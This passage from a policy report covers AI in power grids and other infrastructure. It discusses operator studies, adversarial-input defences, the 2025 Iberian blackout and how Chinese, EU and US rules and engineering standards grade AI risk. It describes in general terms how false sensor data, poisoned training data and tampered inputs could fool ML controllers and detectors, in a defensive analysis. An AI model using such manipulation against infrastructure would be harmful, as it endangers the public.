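An operator's experience gives only partial protection against false instructions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group's accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced group's from 82% to 46%. Control-room operators may do better because they can often check other instruments, so these figures shouldn't go directly into an estimate for a power plant.

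*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) tested how two working, licensed operators responded to false instrument readings in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. In some trials, the simulated reactor was losing coolant while certain indicators falsely showed normal conditions. The operators noticed that some readings didn't fit and once joked that it might be a cyberattack, but they mostly followed their written procedures and left the diagnosis for later. Automatic safety systems also acted during the trials, and the core had enough cooling in every trial.

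The result suggests that operators can keep a plant safe without realising that it is under attack, provided that their procedures and the automatic systems still work. It is weak evidence of how often they would succeed, because Adams and colleagues tested only one crew, which was smaller than normal. The operators also did not have an AI adviser confidently reporting that everything was fine.

Operators also need time to think. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) tested 39 volunteers on a pipeline simulator and found that their performance dropped severely when alarms rose from 10 to 20 per ten minutes. Another account of the study recommends no more than one alarm a minute. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* points out that the participants were students and each run lasted only ten minutes. In a follow-up, *Performance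 of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs and found a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes.

These studies show how an attacker could use false alarms to weaken human approval without deceiving anyone about the instruction itself, though they don't establish a single safe alarm rate. Thirty false alarms in ten minutes leave an operator 20 seconds for each, with no time to examine a proposed set point. A badly tuned AI alarm system can have the same effect without an attacker, which is one reason CISA wants operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

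The time available for human review also depends on the process. A dispatcher may have hours to question tomorrow's demand forecast, but a grid can collapse in seconds. People cannot meaningfully approve actions that must happen that quickly, so fast controls need automatic limits that engineers set in advance.

Training might help controllers stop a false instruction from causing harm. Hagl and colleagues tested controllers at the air traffic control centre in Malmö, Sweden, who had an average of 18 years' experience. None had received training specific to cyberattacks on their systems.

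### Making the model harder to fool

Developers can also strengthen the model itself, which makes a false output less likely but does not limit the damage if one reaches the equipment.

In adversarial training, developers add altered inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. This helped Li and colleagues' voltage model, though they tested it only against the attack methods used in training. Adversarial training also made the share-price model less accurate on unaltered data.

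Zografopoulos and colleagues criticise such defences for being static, because an attacker can study the strengthened model and design a new attack around it. They make the same criticism of methods that clean up the inputs before the model receives them. A simple method of this kind would average the last five readings, which reduces a single false jump of 10 units to 2. But a real jump of 10 would also appear as only 2 at first, which could delay the response to a fault.

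A separate detector can look for altered inputs or unusual outputs. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe price forecasters that also score how abnormal their inputs look. A high score can then call in a person or switch the system to a simpler model. The detector needs protection too, as the mixing-plant experiment showed, and every false alarm gives the operator more work.

Checks based on physics are harder to get around because the attacker can't change physical laws. They can also compare commands with their effects. If the boiler's controller opens the fuel valve wider and the pressure reading stays at exactly 9.6 bar, something is wrong with the valve or the sensor. An attacker could make the false reading rise realistically, but would need a model of the boiler to do so. Like the residual check, this kind of check offers little protection for weather forecasts and prices.

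A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size can alter a model's answer. It is easy to calculate for the earlier model, which added up 200 readings with weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and reported "unstable" when the total was above zero. Changing each reading by up to 0.02 can move the total by at most 0.2. If the total is −0.5, no attack within that limit can raise it above zero and change the answer from "stable". A total of −0.1 has no such guarantee, so the system could refer that case to a person.

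The calculation is much harder for a deep neural network because the range of possible values tends to widen at each layer, so developers can often prove only that the model resists smaller changes than it would actually withstand. The guarantee also applies only up to the assumed limit. An attacker who could change just five readings by more than 2 each could turn −0.5 into a positive total. A certified answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only whether an attacker can change it.

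Moving target defence adjusts the grid to try to keep an attacker's knowledge of it out of date. Suppose two identical power lines share a flow of 100 megawatts equally, and an attacker adds 10 to each reading to make the total look like 120. The false readings of 60 and 60 match the equal split expected of identical lines. If the operator has adjusted one line so that the true flows are 40 and 60, the same attack produces readings of 50 and 70, whereas a real flow of 120 would produce 48 and 72. Each reading is off by only about 2 megawatts, which might not set off an alarm. A larger adjustment would expose the attack more clearly but would move more power away from its cheapest route. The attacker may also notice the new split and recalculate the false readings.

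Operators can vary the model as well as the grid. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a pool of different detectors that decide by majority vote, reasoning that an attack on one often fails on another. But attacks can transfer between models, so the protection depends on how much the detectors differ. The operator also has to maintain all of them.

### From a local fault to a blackout

If a grid's reserves can't cover a shortfall, automatic equipment can disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Power engineers call this load shedding, and they usually choose in advance which loads to disconnect.

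Disconnecting the same load in response to every attack may make some attacks worse. Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, studied attacks that use false signals to link separate parts of a grid, so that small disturbances feed back and grow. On a simulated 14-bus grid, disconnecting the same load stopped one such attack but amplified another. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from ten seconds of grid data whether disconnecting a particular load would restore stability.

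The model was right in 92% of 2,561 test cases, but always predicting "unstable" would have been right in 77%, so the quality of its recommendations is a more useful measure. About 95% of the loads it recommended disconnecting would have restored stability, and it found 68% of the loads that would have worked. For some attacks, no single disconnection would have restored stability.

Here AI is one of the barriers, and it can suffer the same common-cause failure as the boiler's pressure check. Tackett and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails if false sensor data misrepresent the grid. They consider widespread falsification impractical on a large grid, but did not test the effect of one false sensor. The model also needs faster measurements than SCADA systems typically provide.

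In a cascading failure, each loss puts more strain on the equipment that remains. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how quickly this can happen. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, attributed it to many interacting faults, and neither an attack nor an AI error was among them. The most important figures come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), with the time of the full blackout from the trade publication Digital Substation:

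| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

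The problem was high voltage. Many generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work. When high voltage caused some of them to disconnect to prevent damage, the voltage rose further and more disconnected. The three main losses totaled 2,010 megawatts of generation in 20 seconds.

Several barriers failed in ways that would also matter in an attack. According to Digital Substation, grid operators had calculated that morning that the system met the N-1 rule, but that rule covers only the loss of one component. Load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because it responds to falling frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage. Staff manually controlled equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power. About 58% of its capacity was in use at 12:32, and they had no time to connect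 the rest.

Protection settings on individual generators also contributed to the blackout. ENTSO-E found that many of them broke the rules or did not suit the wider system. A relay that protects one solar plant from damage can make a blackout more likely if hundreds of others respond in the same way. Power Peak Digest reports that Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, so restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 15 in Spain.

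The N-1 rule also helps explain why many small false instructions can do more harm than one large one. Suppose a grid keeps 1,000 megawatts in reserve in case its biggest power station fails. An attacker who shuts down that station causes a loss the operator has planned for. But if 40 utilities each have a 50-megawatt battery and use the same compromised forecasting model, the grid could be 2,000 megawatts short at the evening peak. Each utility would see only its own 50-megawatt error, which might seem too small to report.

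Errors have a much larger total effect when they all push in the same direction, as with the 200 readings. If the software in each of 1,000 buildings misjudges demand by 0.1 megawatts in a random direction, the total is typically wrong by about 3 megawatts. If a false price makes every building increase its demand by 0.1 megawatts at once, the total rises by 100 megawatts. Safeguards can also add to the problem. Tackett and colleagues warn that many automated agents could together destabilise the grid if each decided to disconnect a load.

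How quickly a disturbance develops matters as much as its size. Dispatchers who saw 40 batteries discharging at 15:00 would have three hours to start other power stations, whereas the Spanish operators had seconds to respond.

### What the joint guidance recommends

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies recommended safeguards that cover many of these weaknesses. One is to push data from the OT network to the AI system without giving that system standing access back, so that an intruder who takes over the AI has no permanent route to the controllers. Where the data go to a business network, CISA prefers one-way transfer. This design suits forecasting and maintenance advice, but closed-loop AI needs some way to return its commands. The design also can't stop a dispatcher from acting on a false forecast.

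CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. It also advises them to set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. CISA doesn't give numerical thresholds because they depend on the plant. A false output that looks normal won't trigger a threshold unless the operator compares it with independent data, and an attacker might trigger one deliberately to force the plant onto a weaker fallback.

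Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of ordinary machines and users. If a set point changes at 02:00, investigators can then tell whether the model, an employee or another program changed it. Logging doesn't stop the first false instruction, but it could help staff find the cause before the next one. It would also give many utilities records they now lack.

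Other recommendations cover the people and procedures around the model. Staff should learn to check its output against other sensors and their own senses, for example by noticing when a pump sounds or feels wrong. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and contracts should let the operator switch off AI features built into a supplier's product.

The guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal requirements, so an operator must adopt a particular safeguard only if a law, regulation or contract requires it.

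## How do laws and governments grade the risk?

China, the European Union and the United States have each tried to grade AI risks by severity, but they use different criteria. China's framework rates an AI application on a five-step scale. The EU's AI Act grades a system by the purpose for which a company supplies it. In the United States, a 2024 federal scheme grouped harms by how far they would spread, while newer state laws use the number of deaths and the damage in dollars. One scheme may therefore regulate a tool closely while another does not cover it.

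### China's five levels

In September 2025, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, known as TC260, released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from a year earlier, had described the main risks and countermeasures but introduced only the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 grades the risk by three criteria:

- the application scenario, meaning where and for what purpose people use the AI;
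- its level of intelligence;
- the scale of its use.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. China's 2007 rules on workplace accidents use the same Chinese words for the upper four levels and attach numbers to them. A moderate accident kills fewer than three people, a considerable one 3 to 9, a major one 10 to 29, and an extremely serious one 30 or more. The rules set similar bands for injuries and financial losses.

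The numerical thresholds for deaths and damage have not been adopted for AI. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications, uses the five level names without giving figures for deaths or damage at each level, and leaves the method to a national standard.

That standard is also still a draft, which TC260 published in July 2026. China Briefing, a business news service, has described its contents. An assessor first classifies the application by its scenario, capabilities and task. Tasks include decision support and autonomous control, which roughly match advisory and closed-loop AI. The assessor then grades the application by the likelihood and severity of harm, and the highest applicable level becomes the overall level. A pump controller that poses a low risk to information but a major risk to the physical world should therefore count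 as major.

Taking the highest level prevents several harmless results from hiding one dangerous one. It could also put so much infrastructure AI in the top two levels that the scale would no longer help a regulator decide which systems to inspect first.

The practice guide requires everyone who builds or runs an application to have the maturity of their AI security assessed, and their maturity level must be at least as high as the application's grade. If a forecasting tool is graded level 4 and its supplier only reaches level 3, the supplier has to improve or the utility has to find another supplier. The utility must also reach level 4, which could be difficult for a small waterworks that has only bought a product with a model inside it.

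The guide also calls for a way to take over from the AI with one click, return to an earlier version or shut the system down in an emergency. Operators should repeat the security tests every year. If the scenario, intelligence or scale changes significantly, they should check whether the safeguards still work and, if not, return to the planning stage. A utility that let an advisory forecaster start controlling a battery directly would presumably have to recheck its safeguards.

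The guide's tests fit infrastructure less well. For AI that controls physical devices, it asks testers to check for unplanned collisions, violent shaking and frequent freezing, which are more relevant to robots than to equipment such as fuel valves. It asks them to test with tampered inputs and search for backdoors only where AI is involved in "major decisions". A learned boiler controller might therefore pass the physical tests without anyone checking how it responds to a false pressure reading, unless the assessor also treats its settings as major decisions.

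These documents don't give critical infrastructure its own risk grade. Version 1.0 listed failures in critical infrastructure among the risks of applying AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The 2026 practice guide adds that AI in such infrastructure should go through the separate security assessment described in existing infrastructure standards.

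None of this is legally binding. In its announcement, available in English from Geopolitechs, the regulator calls Framework 2.0 a "technical document" of the standards committee. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster. Ten days after the release, TC260 was already looking for organisations to help draft the grading standard.

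The finished standard will probably be a recommended one too. China Briefing notes that regulators often use recommended standards as a benchmark when they enforce binding laws, and that state-owned companies may ask for them in tenders before any law requires them. Since state-owned companies run China's power grid, a tender requirement could affect suppliers of grid software about as much as a law would. The standard may take a while to finish, though, because comments on the draft are open until 13 September 2027. That date looks like a misprint, but it also appears in Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*.

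The framework leaves sector regulators to adapt the grades to their own industries. In July 2026 TC260 asked for participants to draft documents on AI security in finance, healthcare and broadcasting, but not in electricity, water or transport.

### What counts as a safety component in the EU?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, places detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires some others to be transparent, and leaves most alone. It does not grade risk within the high-risk class.

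Under point 2 of Annex III of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Critical digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and internet exchange points.

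As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The preamble is narrower. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its two examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

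A model that monitors the pressure in the city's boiler and cuts the fuel in an emergency fits both the law's definition and its preamble. A model that sets the fuel valve all day fits the definition, because its failure could endanger people, but not the preamble, because the boiler can't run without it. EU courts use preambles to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles. It would also be odd for the law to cover the emergency shutoff but not the controller that could cause an explosion, so a cautious provider would treat the controller as high-risk.

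The preamble also excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, which rules out learned intrusion detectors such as those in the mixing-plant experiment. The model that assesses voltage stability would probably be covered, because it is meant to start emergency measures that protect the grid.

A provider can also argue that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The provider must write down its reasons. A chatbot that sorts maintenance records by date could probably qualify, but the case for exempting one that recommends which safety inspections to postpone would be much weaker.

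Point 2 covers the supply of water but doesn't mention wastewater or payment networks, both of which appear in earlier sections. Annex III treats AI that judges a person's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts fraud detection, so a fraud model that blocks genuine payments isn't classed as high-risk. The EU has separate rules for serious computer incidents at financial firms.

### Railways and aircraft

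Point 2 includes road traffic but not rail or air, which fall under Annex I, a list of existing EU product safety laws. Under the general rule, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that one of these laws covers and that product needs an independent safety check before sale.

Despite that label, the Act's detailed duties don't apply directly to railways, cars, ships and aircraft. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the rail or vehicle laws. A camera system that looks for obstacles on the track therefore still needs railway safety approval, and the AI requirements will apply to it only when the rail rules change.

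Annex I covers aviation safety law only for drones and their equipment. Another article of the Act requires the Commission to consider the AI requirements in future rules on aircraft and air traffic management. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI.

This arrangement avoids having two authorities approve the same train. It also means that the AI Act does not specify how well a train's camera must resist an attack.

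### The duty to resist attack

Article 15 of the Act deals most directly with the attacks in this report. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Providers must guard against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to make the model fail. The article also mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans.

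Article 15 sets no minimum score, so a provider cannot tell from it whether the retrained voltage model, which was right about 95% of the time under attack, is good enough. A fixed figure would be hard to defend, since a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that warns a dispatcher but unacceptable in one that can cut power to a town. European standards bodies are writing more detailed technical standards, and their delays were one reason the EU postponed the duties.

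Providers of AI for infrastructure check their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system. They register it with a national authority, whereas most other high-risk systems go into a largely public EU database. A public list of the AI that protects each country's waterworks would be useful to an attacker. Companies that break the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

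### Serious incidents

The Act also grades events after they happen. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must report such a disruption within two days of learning about it, a death within ten days, and most other serious incidents within 15 days.

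The word "irreversible" could exclude many of the events that people worry about. After the December 2015 attack in Ukraine, crews restored power within six hours. An equivalent failure caused by a manipulated AI system would be a disruption, arguably a serious one, but it would be hard to call irreversible. It would still be reportable if someone died or if it seriously damaged property. The destruction of transformers that take a year to replace is easier to call irreversible, though the Act doesn't explain the term.

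Because the definition includes "indirectly", a false recommendation can count even if a dispatcher approved it. But the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems. If an attacker manipulates a forecasting system that isn't a safety component, this article doesn't require its provider to report the incident.

### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them:

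| AI system | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the high-risk rules start generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Utilities tend to keep equipment for decades, so some AI components could stay outside the rules for a long time.

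The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of what is and isn't high-risk, but the Commission missed that date. Such examples matter a lot for infrastructure because the Act itself gives only two, the water-pressure monitor and the fire alarm.

### The United States

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced two ways of sorting AI risks to infrastructure in 2024. Its April guidelines used the three categories from the first section: attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and failures of AI. These categories group risks by cause and don't rank them by severity.

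A DHS framework from November 2024 came closer to a severity scale. It distinguished harm to a single asset, harm to a sector, harm that crosses sectors, and harm of national significance. One empty battery would be at the lowest level. If forty utilities used the same corrupted forecast, the harm could spread through the electricity sector, and if the resulting blackout stopped water pumps and phone networks, the harm would cross into other sectors. The scale suits common-cause failures because its levels depend on how far the harm spreads, but the framework was voluntary and set no numerical boundaries between levels.

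Both documents were part of a policy that has ended. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the April guidelines on his first day back in office in January 2025. No federal scheme for grading AI in privately owned infrastructure appears to have replaced them. CISA, which is part of DHS, still gives practical advice, including the joint guidance of December 2025, but that guidance doesn't sort systems into severity classes. NIST is planning a profile for trustworthy AI in infrastructure.

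The federal government grades the risk of its own AI. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams, electrical grids and traffic control. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or get a waiver.

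The memorandum binds federal agencies, a few of which run infrastructure. The Department of Energy's Bonneville Power Administration, for example, operates much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest. The memorandum doesn't apply to nearby private utilities, even if they use the same software.

State laws fill some of the gap, but they vary widely. The most relevant is Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025. If an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the act requires whoever deploys it to write a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards such as NIST's. The act sets no risk levels, and it lets deployers write the policy after the system is already running.

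California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

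New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's.

These thresholds are far above the damage that most infrastructure attacks have caused. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would reach neither of California's limits, and the law doesn't add the two together. The dollar limit applies to property damage, so a blackout that cost businesses $2 billion in lost production might not qualify if it caused little physical damage.

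The law also applies only to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The factory's price forecaster from the earlier experiment had about 374,000 adjustable numbers, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per adjustable number per example. Even a billion examples would take only about 2 × 10^15 calculations, and the threshold is more than 40 billion times higher. A utility's maintenance agent might well run on a frontier model, but the duties would fall on the model's developer, not on the utility that gave the agent its permissions.

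### One load forecaster under each scheme

The schemes differ first in what they grade, so their classes can't be converted into one another:

| Scheme | What it grades | Main criteria | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's framework and draft standard | An AI application | Scenario, intelligence and scale; likelihood and severity in the draft | Five levels, with stricter safeguards higher up; recommended, not binding |
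| EU AI Act, Annex III | The intended use of a system | Whether it is a safety component in listed infrastructure | Binding duties from December 2027, with fines |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | An event | Death, serious harm, or serious and irreversible disruption | The provider must report it within 2 to 15 days |
| DHS framework of 2024 | A possible harm | How far it would spread | Voluntary advice |
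| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency's use of AI | Whether the output is a principal basis for decisions that affect rights or safety | Minimum safeguards, or the agency stops using it |
| California SB 53 | A possible event involving a frontier model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, plus listed conduct | Duties for the developer to publish and report |

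Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's electricity demand for a city of two million people. A dispatcher uses the forecast to decide when the battery should discharge.

In China, the application would count as decision support in an important sector and on a large scale. Its advisory role lowers the grade, while the sector and the number of people affected raise it. One careful assessor might reasonably choose moderate and another major, because the levels don't yet have numerical thresholds.

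The forecaster would probably not be high-risk under the EU Act, because it helps the utility run the grid economically and doesn't directly protect anyone. Several decisions and safeguards lie between a forecast and any harm to people, though someone could argue that a very wrong forecast on the coldest evening still endangers them. The case for calling the model a safety component would be much stronger if the utility also used it to decide which customers to disconnect in an emergency.

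In the United States, the risk grade depends on who owns the forecasting model. At a federal power agency, the forecast may be a principal basis for decisions that affect safety, which would make the model high-impact under the memorandum even though a person makes the final choice. The memorandum doesn't apply to a private utility, and California's law doesn't apply there either, because the model is far too small.

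A pressure monitor in a village waterworks gets almost the opposite result. It is high-risk in the EU, because the Act's preamble lists monitoring water pressure as an example and the Act doesn't exempt small supplies. In China, its small scale could place it near the bottom. An assessor who used the legal class to measure severity would conclude that the village monitor in Europe is more dangerous than a forecaster for two million people, which is very unlikely to be true.

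### Are the classes too coarse?

The village monitor illustrates the usual complaint about the EU's approach, which is that one class contains systems whose failures would differ in severity by a factor of thousands. The class doesn't help a regulator with ten inspectors decide where to send them.

Defenders of the Act can reply that the class is meant to decide which duties apply, not to measure severity, and that the risk management the Act requires then has to fit the particular system. A single boundary is also easier to enforce than five, because every extra boundary gives companies something to dispute. These are good arguments for the law, but they are also a reason not to use its classes in a risk assessment. Sector rules can supply finer grades, such as the impact ratings for computer systems on the North American grid.

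China's five levels are not yet as precise as they look, because their names aren't tied to consequences that two assessors would read in the same way. Sheehan and Singer called the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" in 2025, before the draft standard improved it by adding likelihood and severity.

### Does intended use ignore the attacker?

The EU classifies a system by the purpose its provider states, so a forecasting tool sold to save money can fall outside Article 15 even if an attacker could use a false forecast to help cause a blackout. The systems left out this way are mostly advisory, and advisory systems make up most of the AI that power companies are known to use.

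The Act requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only once a system is in the high-risk class. Supporters of this approach can fairly answer that a clever attacker could use almost any software to contribute to harm, so a law that classified systems by their worst imaginable misuse would cover nearly everything. They can also point to other EU laws, such as the NIS2 Directive, which requires many operators in energy, transport, water and other sectors, whether or not they use AI, to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers.

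That reply is convincing for stolen passwords and exposed servers, which such laws were written to address, but less so for a tampered weather feed. Even if the operator's network is secure and its suppliers are honest, the forecast can be wrong because someone changed data the operator never controlled. A general duty to manage risk might cover this attack, but only if the operator thinks of it.

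China's draft starts from the scenario and task, so it would at least grade the forecaster. But it could also underestimate the risk of an attack if the assessor estimates likelihood from ordinary failures, because an attacker could cause a weather error at any time, even one that would happen by chance only once in 50 years.

### How large is large scale?

Scale is one of China's three criteria, and without a number it could mean the people served, the megawatts controlled, the number of installations or the number of companies that use the same model. These measures can rank two systems in opposite orders. A controller at one large power station is a single installation that controls 1,000 megawatts, while a thermostat program in 100,000 homes might control 100 megawatts.

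Letting each sector set its own threshold makes sense, because a threshold in megawatts can't be applied to a bank. Germany's rules on critical infrastructure are one precedent. They generally start from facilities that supply at least 500,000 people and convert that figure into a unit suited to each industry, such as megawatts or cubic metres of water.

Such a threshold would still miss the risk from a shared supplier. If forty utilities each serve 100,000 people and all use the same forecasting model, none of them comes near 500,000, but one corrupted update would affect four million. The regulator would have to count everyone who depends on the model. Only the supplier has the customer list needed for that count, because the utilities usually don't know who its other customers are.

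## How do engineers and sector regulators grade severity?

Engineers and sector regulators use scales with numerical thresholds, which many legal risk classes for AI lack, but few of these scales measure severity directly. Most grade a safeguard, an attacker, a piece of equipment or a software flaw, and only some grade an event that has already happened. Because the scales grade different things, their scores can't be compared.

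### Safety integrity levels

The safety system that cuts the boiler's fuel at 12 bar may do nothing for years and then has to work immediately. IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, grades how reliable a safety function must be on a scale of safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the reliability bands for functions that act no more than once a year. PR electronics, an instrument maker, also lists the bands for functions that act more often or continuously.

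| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Risk reduction (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

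Suppose the boiler's pressure would pass 12 bar once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate a burst boiler no more than once in 2,000 years. The safety system may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. The owner would usually tolerate a worse consequence less often, which would raise the required level. But a SIL isn't a measure of severity, because a mild hazard that arises every year can need the same level as a disastrous one that arises once a century.

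The calculation behind the bands covers random hardware failures. Let λ be the yearly rate at which the fuel shut-off fails without anyone noticing, and T the number of years between tests. The probability that it has failed rises from near zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so the average is λT/2. With λ = 0.01 and yearly tests, the average is 0.005. The pressure passes 12 bar 0.1 times a year, so the boiler should burst 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years.

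That multiplication assumes that high pressure and a failed shut-off are unrelated, but an attacker can cause both at once. If there is a 1% chance each year that an intruder disables the shut-off and then raises the pressure, the boiler would burst about once a century from that cause alone. A SIL 3 shut-off wouldn't help if the intruder could disable it too. An intruder who has read the maintenance schedule can also wait until staff bypass the shut-off to service it. If the bypass lasts eight hours a year, a random rise in pressure has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling within those hours.

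Deceiving the AI controller can invalidate the calculation even if the safety system is untouched. If false readings make the pressure reach 12 bar every two years instead of every ten, the same shut-off would allow a burst about once in 400 years.

A failure probability is also only part of the evidence for a SIL. ABB's *SIL Methodology* explains that engineers must consider the system's architecture, including its redundancy, and how well its development process prevents design errors. IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but the analysis does not produce a failure rate for attacks.

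### AI in safety functions

A trained model doesn't fit this scheme well because its errors don't come from random wear. A deterministic model gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same input, and testing on past data can't show how likely someone is to supply that input on purpose.

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. For the boiler, a learned model could decide when to cut the fuel, a conventional shut-off could guard the boiler while AI controls it, or engineers could use AI to design the shut-off.

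The report classifies the technology by how well safety methods can deal with it. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but additional methods can make up the difference. For Class III, nobody has identified methods that would be enough. A separate scale describes the AI's role and runs from A1 to D. At levels A1 and A2, the AI is part of the safety function. At level D, engineers have separated it well enough that it can't affect safety. The learned boiler controller would probably be at level C, which covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as by making the shut-off act more often.

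TR 5469 discusses adversarial inputs, but it is an informative report with no requirements. A supplier therefore can't use it to certify that a neural network meets SIL 2.

Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements in Part 1, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024. A *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance on the same three uses. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it on 11 April 2026. The scope published by BSI includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, which fall short of a test of how well a model resists attack.

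### Security levels

IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems, grades the attacker that a system must withstand. Its security levels (SLs) run from 1 to 4:

| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation |
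| SL 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation |

The operator divides the plant into zones and sets a target level for each, based on a risk assessment. The achieved level is what the installed equipment and procedures provide. If the boiler's control zone has a target of SL 3 and controllers capable of SL 3, but the staff share one password, the achieved level for identifying users might be only SL 1. The standards' requirements fall into seven areas, so a zone can reach its target for restricting data flows and miss it for identifying users. A supplier's certificate usually shows what a product can do when configured properly, which isn't evidence of the achieved level.

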